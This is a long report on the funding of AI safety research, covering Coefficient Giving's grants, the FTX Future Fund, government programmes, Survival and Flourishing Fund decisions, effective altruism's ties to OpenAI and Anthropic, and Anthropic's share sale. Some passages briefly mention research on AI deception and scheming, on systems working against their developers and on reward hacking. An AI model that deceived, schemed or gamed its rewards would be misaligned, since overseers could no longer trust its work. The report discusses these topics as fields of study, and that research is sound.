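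Schmidt Sciences and the OpenAI Foundation belong only in the wide count. Schmidt Sciences, Eric and Wendy Schmidt's foundation, gave $10 million to 27 AI safety projects in 2025, but most of its AI programme supports useful applications and faster progress. Its safety money goes largely to universities. Ohio State University's *Event Recap* lists awards of $300,000 to $1 million for methods to detect and steer deceptive behaviour in language models. A professor who wins one may do the same research that effective altruists would fund, without having any contact with them.

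The OpenAI Foundation owns a large stake in OpenAI, and Wojciech Zaremba, an OpenAI co-founder, runs the foundation's "AI resilience" programme. Its *Resilience in the age of AI* lists four areas for the programme: engineered pandemics, attacks on critical computer systems, human control over AI models, and the effects of AI on young people. The last area has little to do with catastrophe, so even a broad count of AI safety funding should probably include only part of the $250 million.

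The OpenAI Foundation made grants in 2025, although Manifund's table lists it at zero for that year. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *OpenAI Awards $40.5 Million to a Wide Range of Nonprofits* (2025) reported grants to more than 200 organisations that December. The successor programme, described in the foundation's *Supporting Communities* (2026), gave $50 million to 163 groups such as local newsrooms, arts organisations and community service providers. Manifund reasonably leaves such grants out because its table covers AI safety.

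A wide count of EA money has no natural boundary. The Packard Foundation's *SAFE Artificial Intelligence Forum Institute* records $450,000 for dialogues between leading scientists on AI risk, a third of it from a budget for democracy, rights and governance. If this counts as EA money, the term covers any money spent on AI safety, and saying that EA funds the field is no longer informative. The middle count is the most useful for judging the movement's influence, provided readers don't mistake a donor's history for its grantees' views.

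### How reliable the totals are

The table counts some money twice. In 2025, Coefficient Giving gave BlueDot Impact, a training organisation, $25.6 million over three years, and BlueDot now makes grants of its own. The AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund passed $1.75 million through Manifund that year, and the Long-Term Future Fund used its remaining money to help start the Transformative AI Fund and the first round of Lightcone Commons. Removing BlueDot, Manifund, Lightcone Commons and the Transformative AI Fund from the table would raise Coefficient Giving's 2026 share only from 54% to 56%.

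Coefficient Giving's public database lists $240.6 million in grants from its main AI fund so far in 2026. It omits $160 million for the research organisation Resolution, more than $70 million for Redwood Research, and $10 million for a new institute under the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman. These three unpublished grants total about as much as everything the database lists for that fund this year.

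Several of the 2026 entries are best guesses:

- The OpenAI Foundation said in June that it was finalising more than $130 million in resilience grants. It has published no list of them, and the $250 million is Manifund's estimate for the year.
- Longview's $200 million is a target from a hiring page that Longview has since taken down.
- The figure for Astralis comes from a job advertisement.
- Macroscopic plans to give "up to" $100 million, and that covers all its causes, including animal welfare.
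- The table has $40 million for the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, on the basis of private communications. Manifund's own grants database, Trace, estimates $25 million.

Manifund states in its notes on Trace that it estimates totals for funders that do not report their donations, and that AI does most of the sorting of grants by cause. Most of the uncertain entries in the table are targets or upper limits, so Coefficient Giving's share of this group is more likely to be above 54% than below it. If the OpenAI Foundation gave only $130 million and Longview gave only $60 million again, the share would be 63%.

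The table also covers only grants, so it leaves out what advocacy groups spend on their own campaigns. The Future of Life Institute received cryptocurrency then worth $665 million in 2021, far more than most funders on the list have ever given. The institute has no row in the table, and its published grants for 2025 came to $7 million. An estimate of who pays for public campaigning on AI would also need to include the institute's own spending.

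### Coefficient Giving's own figures

Coefficient Giving reports that it committed $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025 to technical AI safety, security and field-building (training, events, careers and new organisations). It is on course to commit more than $1 billion in 2026, including $352 million in August alone, slightly more than in all of 2025.

The increase surprised the foundation. In his March letter, Berger warned that its AI giving might not rise dramatically in 2026, because grantmakers had little time and new organisations would take a while to grow. Since then, its staff have come to expect transformative AI sooner, partly because of rapid progress in AI coding and AI companies' revenue growth. GiveWell reports that the foundation's main donor, Good Ventures, also has more assets than before and wants to spend them faster.

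Coefficient Giving is also preparing safety organisations for new donors. KQED's *Anthropic’s Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall* reports that Anthropic has pledged 5% of its shares and that its seven co-founders say they will give away 80% of theirs. This money might not make safety funding more stable. In *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, Chen (2026) suspects that much of Tallinn's and Moskovitz's wealth also depends on AI, in which case a crash would hit existing and new donors at the same time.

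The foundation's $351 million for 2025 and the $409 million in the table cover different grants. Manifund reached the higher figure by adding the published grants of two Coefficient Giving funds, $324.3 million from its AI fund and $85 million from its fund for global catastrophic risks more generally. The $351 million includes unpublished grants but covers only the foundation's technical, security and field-building work. With $351 million in the table, the foundation's share for 2025 would be 69% instead of 72%. The growth from 2025 to 2026 would also look steeper, since the $1 billion for 2026 belongs to the same series as the $351 million.

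According to Berger's letter, Coefficient Giving gave $46 million in 2024 and $157 million in 2025 to the still narrower category of technical AI safety, across more than 200 grants. A journalist could therefore report $157 million, $351 million or $409 million for the foundation in 2025, with a source for each figure.

Outside counts of earlier years are lower. *A genealogy of AI safety*, a database of events in the field up to June 2026, documents $177 million in individual grants from Open Philanthropy, as the foundation was then called, and gives annual totals that add up to $304.5 million through 2024. Another count puts the total at about $336 million from 2017 to 2024, roughly 12% of everything the foundation gave. These counts use narrower definitions than the foundation does, since its own figure for 2024 alone is half of that $336 million. On either of the two larger totals, the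 commitment for 2026 is about three times everything the foundation gave to AI safety up to 2024.

AI has also become a larger part of the foundation's work. The $351 million was about a third of the roughly $1 billion it directed to all causes in 2025. Smith reports that the foundation is on track to give $2 billion in 2026, about half of it for AI safety. Donors other than Moskovitz and Tuna supplied more than $200 million of the 2025 total, though the foundation does not say how much of that was for AI.

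### The largest grants and the speed of decisions

In 2017 Open Philanthropy's biggest AI grant was $30 million to OpenAI, then a nonprofit. Two years later it gave $55 million over five years to found the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a policy institute at Georgetown University. Grants of that size used to be rare. Coefficient Giving says that most of its grants above $20 million for reducing catastrophic risks date from 2026.

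The largest grant, $160 million, went to Resolution, a new organisation led by Geoffrey Irving that works on alignment, or getting AI systems to do what people intend. According to Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, $108 million is base funding and the other $52 million depends on hiring and on how much computing the researchers need. The money will pay for computing and for salaries well above those at universities and nonprofits, though Resolution cannot match the shares that AI companies give their staff. Resolution wants AI systems to do part of the theoretical work. It aims either to speed up progress on alignment or to find evidence of why alignment is hard.

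Part of Resolution began with a much smaller grant. Manifund's *Regranting in 2026* (2026) says that four people who give out money on its behalf put $143,000 into a new research group called Timaeus in August 2023. Timaeus later merged with Resolution. Manifund tells this story in an appeal for donations, so it naturally chose a success, but the example shows that a funder with a tiny share of the total can still affect which organisations exist.

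Other large grants went to organisations that the foundation had supported for years. Redwood Research studies how to prevent harm from AI systems that may be working against their developers. It received about $25 million between 2021 and 2023, then $36 million in November 2025, and now more than $70 million for the next two years. Epoch AI, which tracks progress in AI, received $68 million over three years, more than double what it received over the previous four. Much of this money covers several years, so these organisations will not spend the full $1 billion committed in 2026 during that year.

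Coefficient Giving made such grants possible partly by shortening its investigations and dropping steps that caused delay, especially for proposals clearly above its standard. A typical grant now needs active approval from only one person besides the grantmaker who investigated it. Resolution's grant took six weeks from the first conversation to confirmation. Coefficient Giving approved Tsimerman's $10 million grant twelve days after first speaking to him. The money is for an institute that will encourage leading mathematicians to work on AI safety.

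Grantmakers also now encourage organisations they trust to ask for more. In September the foundation launched Project Tailwind to find people to start new safety organisations, with funding from $200,000 to more than $200 million. Giving money this quickly makes sense if transformative AI is only a few years away, but it also means that fewer people check each grant. The foundation concedes that the amount it gives is only a proxy for progress, and most of the large grants are too recent for anyone to judge their results.

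The foundation also invests in companies that work on AI safety or biosecurity, and expects to make several more investments over the coming years. By default it gives the shares to the Against Malaria Foundation, so any gains would fund bednets. This also means the foundation doesn't make AI policy grants while holding a financial interest in companies that the policies would affect.

### Governments and AI companies

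*A genealogy of AI safety* concludes that government money overtook philanthropy around 2023. The public programmes it lists total about $339 million. Britain provided most of this, with $159 million for its AI Security Institute and $74 million for a programme at its research agency ARIA. The United States provided $40 million across three programmes, Canada $36.5 million, Australia almost $20 million and the European Union almost $10 million.

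The largest donor's own figures contradict the conclusion. Coefficient Giving committed $519 million in 2024 and 2025 together, more than all the public money in the database over all years. Governments' share looked larger in the database because it could document only part of the foundation's grants. The database probably understates public spending too, since for the British institute it counts an initial £100 million and one research fund but not the annual budgets since. Governments have become important funders, but on the available figures they have not replaced philanthropy.

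Some programmes also combine public and private money. The fund in the British total, the Alignment Project, has more than £27 million from backers that include Schmidt Sciences, the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft. Open Philanthropy supplied $5 million of a $20 million programme at the US National Science Foundation. Researchers with government grants may therefore be receiving philanthropic money without knowing it.

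Berger told Smith that government institutes have found it hard to keep staff, and that philanthropy can build expertise before governments are ready to regulate. He has an interest in saying so, but the two kinds of funder do have different strengths. A foundation can approve a grant in twelve days, and a government institute can use the authority of the state to negotiate access to companies' models.

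AI companies give outside researchers modest support relative to their size. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, set up a fund of just over $10 million in 2023 and now appears to be winding it down. Thinking Machines Lab's *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026) offers up to $50,000 per project in credits for the company's own model-training service. The largest commitment is from Nvidia, which has promised computing it values at $250 million over five years for British research on the safety and security of AI agents.

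Companies almost certainly spend far more on their own safety teams, but they do not publish comparable figures. One early estimate, now far out of date, was about $32 million a year for four companies together, when each team had perhaps 5 to 40 people. If a company now employed 200 safety researchers at $1 million a year each, which MacAskill mentions as a starting package at some employers, their pay would total $200 million a year, not counting computing. A few companies with teams of that size could match Coefficient Giving's spending, but outsiders cannot tell whether they do.

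Even with full access to the accounts, working out who pays for AI safety would require deciding what counts as safety. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and training favours the kind they prefer, began partly as safety research. It is now a standard way to make chatbots useful enough to sell. *A genealogy of AI safety* found 25 papers on it and related methods in 2021 and 1,777 in 2025. If all such work counted as safety, AI companies would be by far the largest funders of the field. Excluding it entirely would leave out one of the field's most widely used results.

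The same database lists a further $268 million that investors have put into five start-ups selling AI security or tools for understanding models. These investors expect a return, so their money goes to problems that customers will pay to solve. Research on dangers that no customer has yet faced still depends mostly on donors, governments and what AI companies choose to spend.

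## How donors and a shared community shape the field

A donor can pay for most of a field's research without controlling it, since a professor may take a foundation's money and do what she had planned to do anyway. Effective altruism shapes AI safety only if the field looks different from how it would have looked without the movement. EA donors could make that difference by choosing which work to fund, EA courses and networks by affecting who joins the field, or EA members by setting the vocabulary and deciding what counts as good evidence.

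Testing the influence of donors, courses and shared ideas requires a different comparison for each. Donors have influence if a topic grows when they start funding it and shrinks when they stop, and if nobody else would have funded it. Courses have influence if the people they admit enter the field more often than equally able applicants they reject. Shared ideas have influence if outsiders would describe the same results differently or draw other conclusions from them. Such comparisons are rare, and most of the evidence is about funding.

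### One foundation's preferences

In 2024 Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, put much of its technical safety money into evaluations, which test what AI systems can do and how they behave. *Brief analysis of OP Technical AI Safety Funding*, a LessWrong post, sorted the foundation's public grants by topic and found that 68% of the $28 million in technical grants listed for that year had gone to evaluations and benchmarks.

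Most of these grants came from a single call for proposals on benchmarks for language models. Such a call can influence what a field studies. The foundation describes the work it wants, researchers who need money write proposals to match, and students who join the winning labs learn to build benchmarks.

Grants for all other technical work fell from $62.1 million in 2022 to $43.4 million in 2023 and a projected $10.8 million in 2024. The post's author feared that evaluations would show people when dangerous systems had arrived but not stop anyone from building them.

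These figures are rough because the author spent a few hours on them and sorted most grants by name alone. Coefficient Giving now puts its technical grants for 2024 at $46 million, so the post probably missed a large part of them. Annual totals also fluctuate because the foundation often makes large grants that cover several years. *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* gives the example of $11 million over five years for a research centre at Berkeley.

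The fall may reflect a shortage of staff rather than a dislike of other topics. In September 2023 Ajeya Cotra was the only grantmaker at Open Philanthropy who worked mainly on technical AI safety. One person can probably compare forty benchmark proposals much faster than forty unrelated research plans, so the shortage could have narrowed the field as much as anyone's opinion of evaluations did.

Some of the evaluation work would have happened anyway, since AI companies need to test their products and Britain had set up an institute to test advanced models. Open Philanthropy's funding call probably had more effect on who did the work and how soon than on whether it was done. Funding cuts would matter more for theoretical research, because few other funders want to support it.

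Critics make a similar complaint about mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain how a model's internal parts produce its answers. In Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity*, Hendrycks calls the enthusiasm for it "misguided" and blames Anthropic's leaders and grantmakers associated with them. The academics Naomi Saphra and Sarah Wiegreffe give a more ordinary explanation, that students needed advisers and funders needed people to fund. Google DeepMind has since pulled back from some of its own work on the subject, so researchers with other funding can move away from a topic even if it is popular with donors.

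### The FTX Future Fund

The field gained a second very large donor in February 2022, when Bankman-Fried's FTX Foundation launched the Future Fund. According to *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation*, the fund had given about $20 million to AI safety by June and perhaps $32 million by August. It awarded $5 million to the nonprofit Ought to build Elicit, an AI research assistant, and $1.5 million to Lionel Levine at Cornell University for work on alignment theory. It also gave $250,000 for a survey on when AI would exceed human performance.

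The fund also reached people with no previous ties to effective altruism. In Hendrix's *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power* (2024), Shazeda Ahmed, a researcher at the University of California, Los Angeles who studies the AI safety community, says that some grants bought computer science professors out of teaching so they could do research. In her account, the professors saw this as an ordinary grant and did not ask about the philosophy behind it.

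FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November 2022, and the fund closed nine months after opening. US bankruptcy law lets an estate reclaim some payments made in the 90 days before a filing, and many groups that received money after mid-August had to return it. A group that had already spent its grant on salaries could end up in debt. Other groups may never have received the money the fund promised them, so the $32 million figure could be too high.

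The collapse also took away several hundred million dollars a year that effective altruists had expected from FTX across all their causes. By September 2023 the Long-Term Future Fund reported a shortfall of about $450,000 a month, though this was partly because Open Philanthropy had changed how it supported the fund.

FTX's bankruptcy was close to an experiment in what happens when a field loses a major donor. Ahmed began her research in 2022 and asked her co-authors why the work would matter if the whole community had dissolved a year later. She told Hendrix that by 2024 the community was bigger than ever. The field could evidently survive without FTX, but this does not show that it could have survived without effective altruism, because its main remaining donors had histories in or near the movement. ChatGPT also appeared in the same month as the bankruptcy and brought a great deal of new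 interest in AI.

### Conditions on what grantees say

A donor's choices can also affect what people say in public. In 2026 the company that runs grant rounds for the Survival and Flourishing Fund announced that it did not want to work with people who spread messages advocating violence, or to recommend funding for work that would "foreseeably inflame and coarsen public ...".

On 30 September the fund published its recommendations for the year's main round, which included a grant to the alignment researcher John Wentworth. Three days later, Manifund reports, the fund withdrew the recommendation because of public statements by Wentworth that it called "objectionable, disturbing, and contrary to the values of SFF". He had already received an earlier, faster grant, but the donors would not pay the rest of the money.

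Few people would object to a rule against advocating violence. The rule about inflaming debate is harder to apply, because a campaigner who calls a company's plans reckless has to guess whether the fund will think the word too strong. Donors are free to choose whom they support, and this fund announced its decision openly. But researchers have more reason to keep quiet when there are fewer other places they can apply to for funding.

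In the same round, staff could overrule the evaluators who were supposed to judge applications. Ethan Ashkie, who heads the company, admitted that it had not gone ahead with some applications the evaluators wanted to fund, and that some of them had protested. The company asked nine outside organisations, including the Center for AI Safety, for their opinions on 30 to 35 disputed grants, but later clarified that this panel could not approve or veto anything.

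### From reading group to job

*Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (Ahmed, Jaźwińska, Ahlawat and colleagues, 2024) describes an imaginary computer science student who worries about the ethics of AI. She joins a student group, reads Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* and follows online debates about how to do the most good. After university she takes a job building language models at a technology company and reads safety papers in her spare time. Ahmed and colleagues think many real people follow a similar path.

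In 2026 a newcomer could move much faster with the help of BlueDot Impact, which has run AI safety courses since 2022. A software engineer who wants to try a small research project can apply for up to $20,000. The application takes about 15 minutes, and she gets an answer in five days on average. If she then wants to leave her job and work on AI safety full-time, she can apply for up to $200,000 and wait twelve days on average for an answer. BlueDot also offers seed grants and introductions to Coefficient Giving and Longview for people who want to start an organisation.

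By 1 November 2026, Manifund had counted 1,276 BlueDot grants worth $9.15 million, an average of about $7,200. All but 27 dated from 2026. BlueDot's staff grew from 6 to 20 in six months, and it plans to employ about 50 people within a year. It is also building a campus in San Francisco for more than 200 people. It has raised $71 million, more than a third of it from a single Coefficient Giving grant. In September, Coefficient Giving also handed over its programme for people changing careers to BlueDot.

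Many newcomers next look for a mentor. The best-known mentoring programme, MATS, pairs beginners with established researchers. Open Philanthropy's *Our progress in 2024 and plans for 2025* says MATS takes in more than 100 people a year, and credits it and similar programmes with some of the field's best technical talent. The foundation funds these programmes, so it is partly judging its own grants.

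Personal connections help people get hired. Alex Altair, an independent researcher who recently recruited a team, told Transformer that hiring someone he knew was far easier than vetting a stranger from the internet. Transformer also reports that METR, which tests advanced models, has hired people from Coefficient Giving, Longview and 80,000 Hours. METR began inside a research centre whose founder used to work at OpenAI and is married to a senior AI adviser at Coefficient Giving. These ties, though common in small fields, connect researchers both to their funders and to the companies they assess.

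BlueDot's grant count doesn't show how many of its grantees would have entered the field anyway. Applications to MATS have risen about twentyfold in three years, and the programme is now nearly as hard to get into as Harvard. Saphra says that universities also have no shortage of students who want to study AI safety. With so many applicants, the programmes probably have less effect on the size of the field than they did a decade ago. Their choice of whom to admit matters more, and the best evidence of its effect would be what happened to the applicants they narrowly rejected.

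Some insiders worry about how the field recruits and teaches newcomers. *Ideas for improving epistemics in AI safety outreach* raises the concern that people skim reading group texts and leave believing the conclusions without understanding the arguments. *Now what why field builders need more skin in the game* mocks a "classic EA pyramid scheme argument", in which anyone who recruits two others has doubled their impact. If everyone followed that advice, nobody would do the research.

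### How the field decides what to believe

Ahmed and colleagues studied how people who work on AI safety keep their community going. They first looked at whom the Future Fund had paid, then at four activities: online forums and career advice, forecasting, safety research, and prize competitions. They conclude that effective altruists, longtermists and people who study existential risk have merged into one "epistemic community", a group that shares values and ways of producing knowledge.

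In their account, building the community and producing its knowledge reinforce each other. People post research on the same forums where newcomers make friends, and others quickly build on it without waiting for peer review. In *AI Safety with Shazeda Ahmed*, an episode of the philosophy podcast Overthink, Ahmed said that members tended to come from computer science, engineering, statistics, mathematics, physics and philosophy, and had often read the same few books by Bostrom, MacAskill and Ord. Most of the people she interviewed were very earnest, but not all called themselves effective altruists. Some wore the movement's merchandise but said they just liked the people.

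The study shows how the ideas spread, but it started from an EA donor's grants, so it was bound to find a lot of effective altruism. Ahmed and colleagues also chose not to examine other groups in depth, so they cannot say whether AI safety is more closed than comparable fields. AI ethics may be just as closed. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025), an analysis of more than 6,000 papers, found that safety and ethics researchers mostly stay within their own networks. Ahmed is also a critic, and told Overthink that established institutions had fallen for "hype".

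Most of the field's vocabulary predates its ties to effective altruism. *Mind the Gap!* traces the field's way of thinking to Bostrom and Yudkowsky, and its technical agenda to *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 paper that listed problems such as reward hacking, where a system scores well without doing what its designers wanted. Effective altruists did not invent these terms, but they helped spread them and gave people a moral reason to care about them.

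Donors and the shared community may have had more effect on standards of evidence. To join the Alignment Forum, a leading venue for alignment research, an author must earn the trust of existing members, for example by posting good work on LessWrong. A job in alignment is not enough. When David Krueger, an AI professor in Montreal, asked researchers outside universities why they did not publish in the usual academic venues, a typical answer was that they already worked with everyone they wanted to talk to.

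Research on "scheming", in which an AI system secretly pursues its own aims, shows why this could matter. A group of scientists quoted by Transformer compared it to research on ape language fifty years ago, when researchers who hoped to find language read too much into what the animals did. The scientists pointed out that a small, close-knit set of authors had written most of the papers on scheming, and that people who already fear rogue AI may be too quick to see scheming. They still took the danger seriously and wanted stricter methods.

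Effective altruism is only one reason for weak peer review. Machine learning researchers generally now post papers online before peer review, because journals and conferences are too slow. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety organisation Apollo Research, says that three months at the frontier of AI is like three years elsewhere. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) proposes keeping this speed but requiring researchers to share their materials publicly, so that outsiders can check work that the community now often accepts on trust.

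The AI safety community is close-knit, but its members do not all think alike. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), based on interviews with 17 experts, found more opposition than expected to standard views, such as the belief that the main danger is a takeover by misaligned AI, though 17 people cannot represent the whole field. According to *Studying People to Study AI* (2026), the field has also responded to complaints that it was too narrow by including more work on governance and on the wider systems in which people use AI.

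Ahmed thinks these ideas now reach the public through funded channels. In *7 Questions With Shazeda Ahmed*, she told UCLA DataX that philanthropists pay to place journalists in major newsrooms, and that some of these journalists arrive with the community's assumptions. She also said that about a fifth of the people on *Time* magazine's recent lists of influential figures in AI come from AI safety. Transformer published a harsh account of the field's insularity even though Coefficient Giving is its main funder, which is a counterexample to the suspicion that donors buy agreement.

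### Few people deciding for many

In 2021 the researchers Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp argued in *Democratising Risk* that a small group should not decide how humanity deals with existential risk. Their case runs roughly like this:

1. Decisions about which catastrophes matter most, and how much risk to accept, depend partly on moral views.
2. The people who study and fund the subject are few, and many of them hold moral views that most of humanity does not share.
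3. Their decisions could affect everyone.
4. So a much wider range of people should have a say.

The second premise is the easiest to check, and at least its claim about numbers holds for AI safety. Manifund estimates that Coefficient Giving has the equivalent of 75 people working on AI. Twelve part-time advisers, two of them anonymous, made the recommendations for the Survival and Flourishing Fund's $63 million main round. Lightcone Commons lists fifteen evaluators for about $45 million.

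Some people have roles at more than one funder. Lowe Lundin runs the Transformative AI Fund and also evaluates applications for Lightcone Commons, while JueYan Zhang runs the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund and sits on an advisory board at Schmidt Sciences. Separate funds may also share a donor. Open Philanthropy, for example, provided about 40% of the Long-Term Future Fund's money in 2022. An applicant with an unfashionable idea may therefore have fewer than thirteen independent chances among the thirteen listed funders.

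Defenders can reply that critics know so much about these funders because the funders publish so much. The LessWrong analysis used a grant list downloaded from Open Philanthropy, which would be impossible with many private donors. However, the lists are incomplete, and they change. In the second half of September 2026, the 2025 total for one Coefficient Giving fund fell from $97 million to about $85 million, apparently because staff had redated or recategorized some grants. Funders also publish grants only after deciding on them, so outsiders can object to a grant but have no part in the decision.

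Some funders have spread grant decisions among more people. The Survival and Flourishing Fund gives around 40 people budgets of roughly $400,000 to $500,000 each, from which they can approve fast grants. This makes it less likely that a good project will go unfunded because one person overlooked its merits. The public still has no say in these decisions, which was Cremer and Kemp's main concern.

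New donors are a better solution for researchers, though not for the public. In September 2026 Jan Beckers committed €50 million over three to seven years to the GTR fund, which accepts applicants from anywhere and at any career stage. The data company Mercor has promised $5 million for safety research in Britain and the United States, and a US government programme called AI Forge offers universities awards of about $1.5 million. These sums are small compared with Coefficient Giving's, but a researcher rejected by one foundation can now apply to others.

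In the early years, EA donors had almost nobody else to share funding decisions with. *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* cites an estimate that total spending on AI safety was about $9 million in 2017. Krueger says most academics then regarded alignment as "very fringe". US federal agencies have shown little interest in it since. If EA donors had waited for a more representative group to form, much of the early research would probably not have happened. This is a good defence of how the field began, but it gets weaker as AI safety becomes mainstream.

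### The charge that the movement funds itself

Jacob Davis argues in Jacobin's *Effective Altruism Is Increasingly Just Funding Itself* (2026) that the movement has drifted from helping distant strangers to supporting its own members. By his count, Coefficient Giving spent nearly $490 million of its roughly $840 million in 2025 on long-term and existential risks, mostly AI, and only about $150 million on global health and development. He says nobody has a workable plan for making AI safe and that much safety research mainly makes AI more capable. In his view, the money instead pays for conferences, think tanks and fellowships that serve a "self-selecting" community close to the technology industry.

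Davis also argues that AI safety is no longer neglected, because investors have valued Anthropic at more than $1 trillion. But investors bought the shares hoping to profit from powerful AI, and very little of that sum will pay for research on its dangers. His point that safety research can speed up AI is stronger, but it would mean that the grants are harmful or help AI companies, not that they support the movement's own members.

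The spending figures for 2026 also contradict the word "increasingly", because health funding has surged this year to roughly the same level as AI safety funding. About half of the foundation's money is now going to people outside the EA community. Davis may still be right about the trend if the surge is a one-off.

The rest of the charge depends on who receives the AI money, and we can't tell that from how funding is split between causes. Testing Davis's claim would require finding out which recipients had ties to effective altruism before they applied. Checking afterwards would exaggerate the problem, because the grants create ties. An engineer who uses a BlueDot grant to leave her job, move to San Francisco and work beside other grantees will look like an insider a year later, even if she knew nobody in the movement when she applied.

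## Effective altruists and the AI companies

Many effective altruists work at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Nolan and Forlini explain that these employees joined because they thought AI could do humanity enormous good and could also destroy it. The movement's donors also got involved early, first by giving money to OpenAI and later by buying shares in Anthropic.

### The grant to OpenAI

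OpenAI was still a nonprofit when it asked Open Philanthropy about money for safety research. The foundation responded with a more ambitious proposal, which it explained in *OpenAI — General Support* (2017). It would give OpenAI $10 million a year for three years and receive no shares. Karnofsky would join OpenAI's board and, with one other director, oversee its safety and governance work.

The foundation expected the partnership to do more good than the money. It reasoned that if transformative AI arrived within twenty years, a leading developer would probably have far more influence over the outcome than any group that worked only on risk. Karnofsky planned to visit about once a week and argue for alignment research. The foundation also hoped that safety work at a prestigious company would look like a respectable career to talented researchers.

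Open Philanthropy disclosed its close personal ties to OpenAI. Its technical advisers included Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, both OpenAI researchers, who shared a house with Karnofsky. Karnofsky was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. The foundation had singled out OpenAI and DeepMind as the most suitable partners largely on its technical advisers' views, though it also consulted other AI companies and safety organisations before deciding.

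The grant drew criticism within weeks. Hoffman (2017), in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*, wrote that it was larger than all the foundation's other AI safety grants combined. He argued that if the sum meant little to OpenAI, OpenAI must be getting something else from the deal, namely the endorsement of a funder people trusted on safety.

It is hard to tell what the board seat achieved. In *What happened to the OpenPhil OpenAI board seat*, a commenter who had reread messages from the time and spoken to Karnofsky says that Karnofsky made room for safety concerns and encouraged OpenAI's leaders to spend time on them, but that one director's influence is difficult to establish. The foundation had set itself a stricter test in 2017: whether the partnership led to concrete differences in what OpenAI did.

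### The founding of Anthropic

Dario Amodei left OpenAI partly because he thought it was not focusing enough on safety, according to *Anthropic was supposed to be a ‘safe’ alternative to OpenAI* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). He, his sister and five others founded Anthropic in early 2021.

That May, Anthropic (2021) announced that it had raised $124 million. Jaan Tallinn led the round, and the other investors included Dustin Moskovitz, the Center for Emerging Risk Research and Eric Schmidt, who has no particular tie to effective altruism. The centre, now called Macroscopic, appears among Manifund's thirteen AI safety funders.

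In 2022, a few months before FTX collapsed, Bankman-Fried led the next round, which raised $580 million. Anthropic named his colleagues Caroline Ellison and Nishad Singh among the other investors, along with Tallinn and the centre again. Anthropic had about 40 employees at the time.

The two rounds together raised $704 million, more than twenty times the grant to OpenAI. Anthropic also needed the money more, since it was a new company that expected to focus on research at first. EA-linked donors therefore probably did much more to build Anthropic than to build OpenAI.

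### The removal of Sam Altman

On 17 November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, and said he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Nearly all the staff threatened to leave, and he was back within five days. Many people in Silicon Valley still believe that effective altruists tried to seize the company.

Two of the four directors who voted against Altman had a history in the movement. Helen Toner had worked at Open Philanthropy and then at the Georgetown policy institute it had paid to set up. Tasha McCauley had been a trustee of EV, the charity that housed several EA organisations. The other two, OpenAI's chief scientist Ilya Sutskever and the Quora founder Adam D'Angelo, had no comparable history. Karnofsky had left the board in 2021.

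Commenters on the EA Forum post *Anthropic is not being consistently candid* disagree about whether EA explains the OpenAI board's dismissal of Altman. One considers that explanation false, because any board could dismiss a chief executive for misleading it, and because the majority needed D'Angelo's vote. Another replies that nearly all the alleged misconduct concerned safety procedures. This commenter says that both camps saw the fight as a referendum on EA and AI safety by the time Sutskever and the chief technology officer, Mira Murati, switched to Altman's side. The board had also chosen Emmett Shear, whom the commenter describes as a rationalist, to replace Altman.

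Both commenters could be right, since one is mainly explaining why the board acted and the other why it lost. A law firm that later reviewed the dismissal for OpenAI concluded that the directors acted because they had lost trust in Altman, not because of worries about product safety or the pace of development. This is evidence against an EA coup, but EA may still have had a milder influence, because a director who thinks the company might build something catastrophic has more reason to insist on honest answers from its CEO.

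The episode also bears on the theory behind the 2017 grant. The directors had the legal power to dismiss Altman and used it, but they could not keep him out once the staff and Microsoft, OpenAI's main investor, opposed the decision.

### Whether Anthropic's leaders are effective altruists

In 2025 Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, told *Wired* that she was not an expert on effective altruism, did not "identify with that terminology" and had the impression that it was "a bit of an outdated term". Amanda Askell, a philosopher who helps shape the character of the company's Claude models, said she had met effective altruists there but that it was "not a theme of the organization". Curi and Caputo (2026) report in *Trump allies open new front on Anthropic CEO* that Dario Amodei has told interviewers he is not a member of the movement.

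Judged by how they describe themselves, all three are outside the movement, though that may not always have been true. A commenter on the forum post quotes the website for Daniela Amodei and Karnofsky's 2017 wedding, which described both of them as "excited about effective altruism". Others thought it was unfair to use a wedding website against her.

Their history suggests otherwise. Dario Amodei was the 43rd person to sign the Giving What We Can pledge and wrote a guest post for GiveWell's blog. Askell was the 67th person to sign the pledge. Karnofsky joined Anthropic in January 2025. When the forum post appeared that year, the trust that can in theory exercise significant control over the company had three members: a former managing director of GiveWell, the head of a charity that GiveWell had long supported, and Zachary Robinson of the Centre for Effective Altruism.

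Investors linked to effective altruism led both of Anthropic's early funding rounds. The $704 million they helped raise is small compared with the $1.5 trillion valuation at which the company went public, and most of its capital now comes from investors with no connection to the movement.

Anthropic's beliefs strongly resemble those of effective altruism. Jared Kaplan, another founder, recalls sharing a car with Dario Amodei when both were doctoral students and discussing how to investigate which charitable causes "could do the most good". That is nearly the definition of effective altruism. Anthropic's first company value commits it to maximising good outcomes for humanity in the long run.

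The leaders may well be describing themselves accurately, since people can leave a movement or never feel part of it. Askell's remark is harder to defend because it concerns the company. An Anthropic employee who identifies as an effective altruist commented that the firm is "vastly more EA-flavored than almost any other large company", though vastly less so than actual EA organisations. He thought the *Wired* quotations were misleading on their own, but sympathised with anyone facing a journalist looking for damning remarks. Another commenter worried that the movement's reputation suffers when people who would reflect well on it distance themselves from it.

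### The share sale and the promised gifts

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026. Its seven founders have pledged to give away 80% of their equity, which the Associated Press values at $112 billion at the offer price, an average of $16 billion each. By comparison, Coefficient Giving has directed a little over $8 billion since 2014. Anthropic also plans to put 5% of its shares, worth about $75 billion at the same valuation, into a new Public Benefit Fund. It matches its employees' gifts of equity with its own shares.

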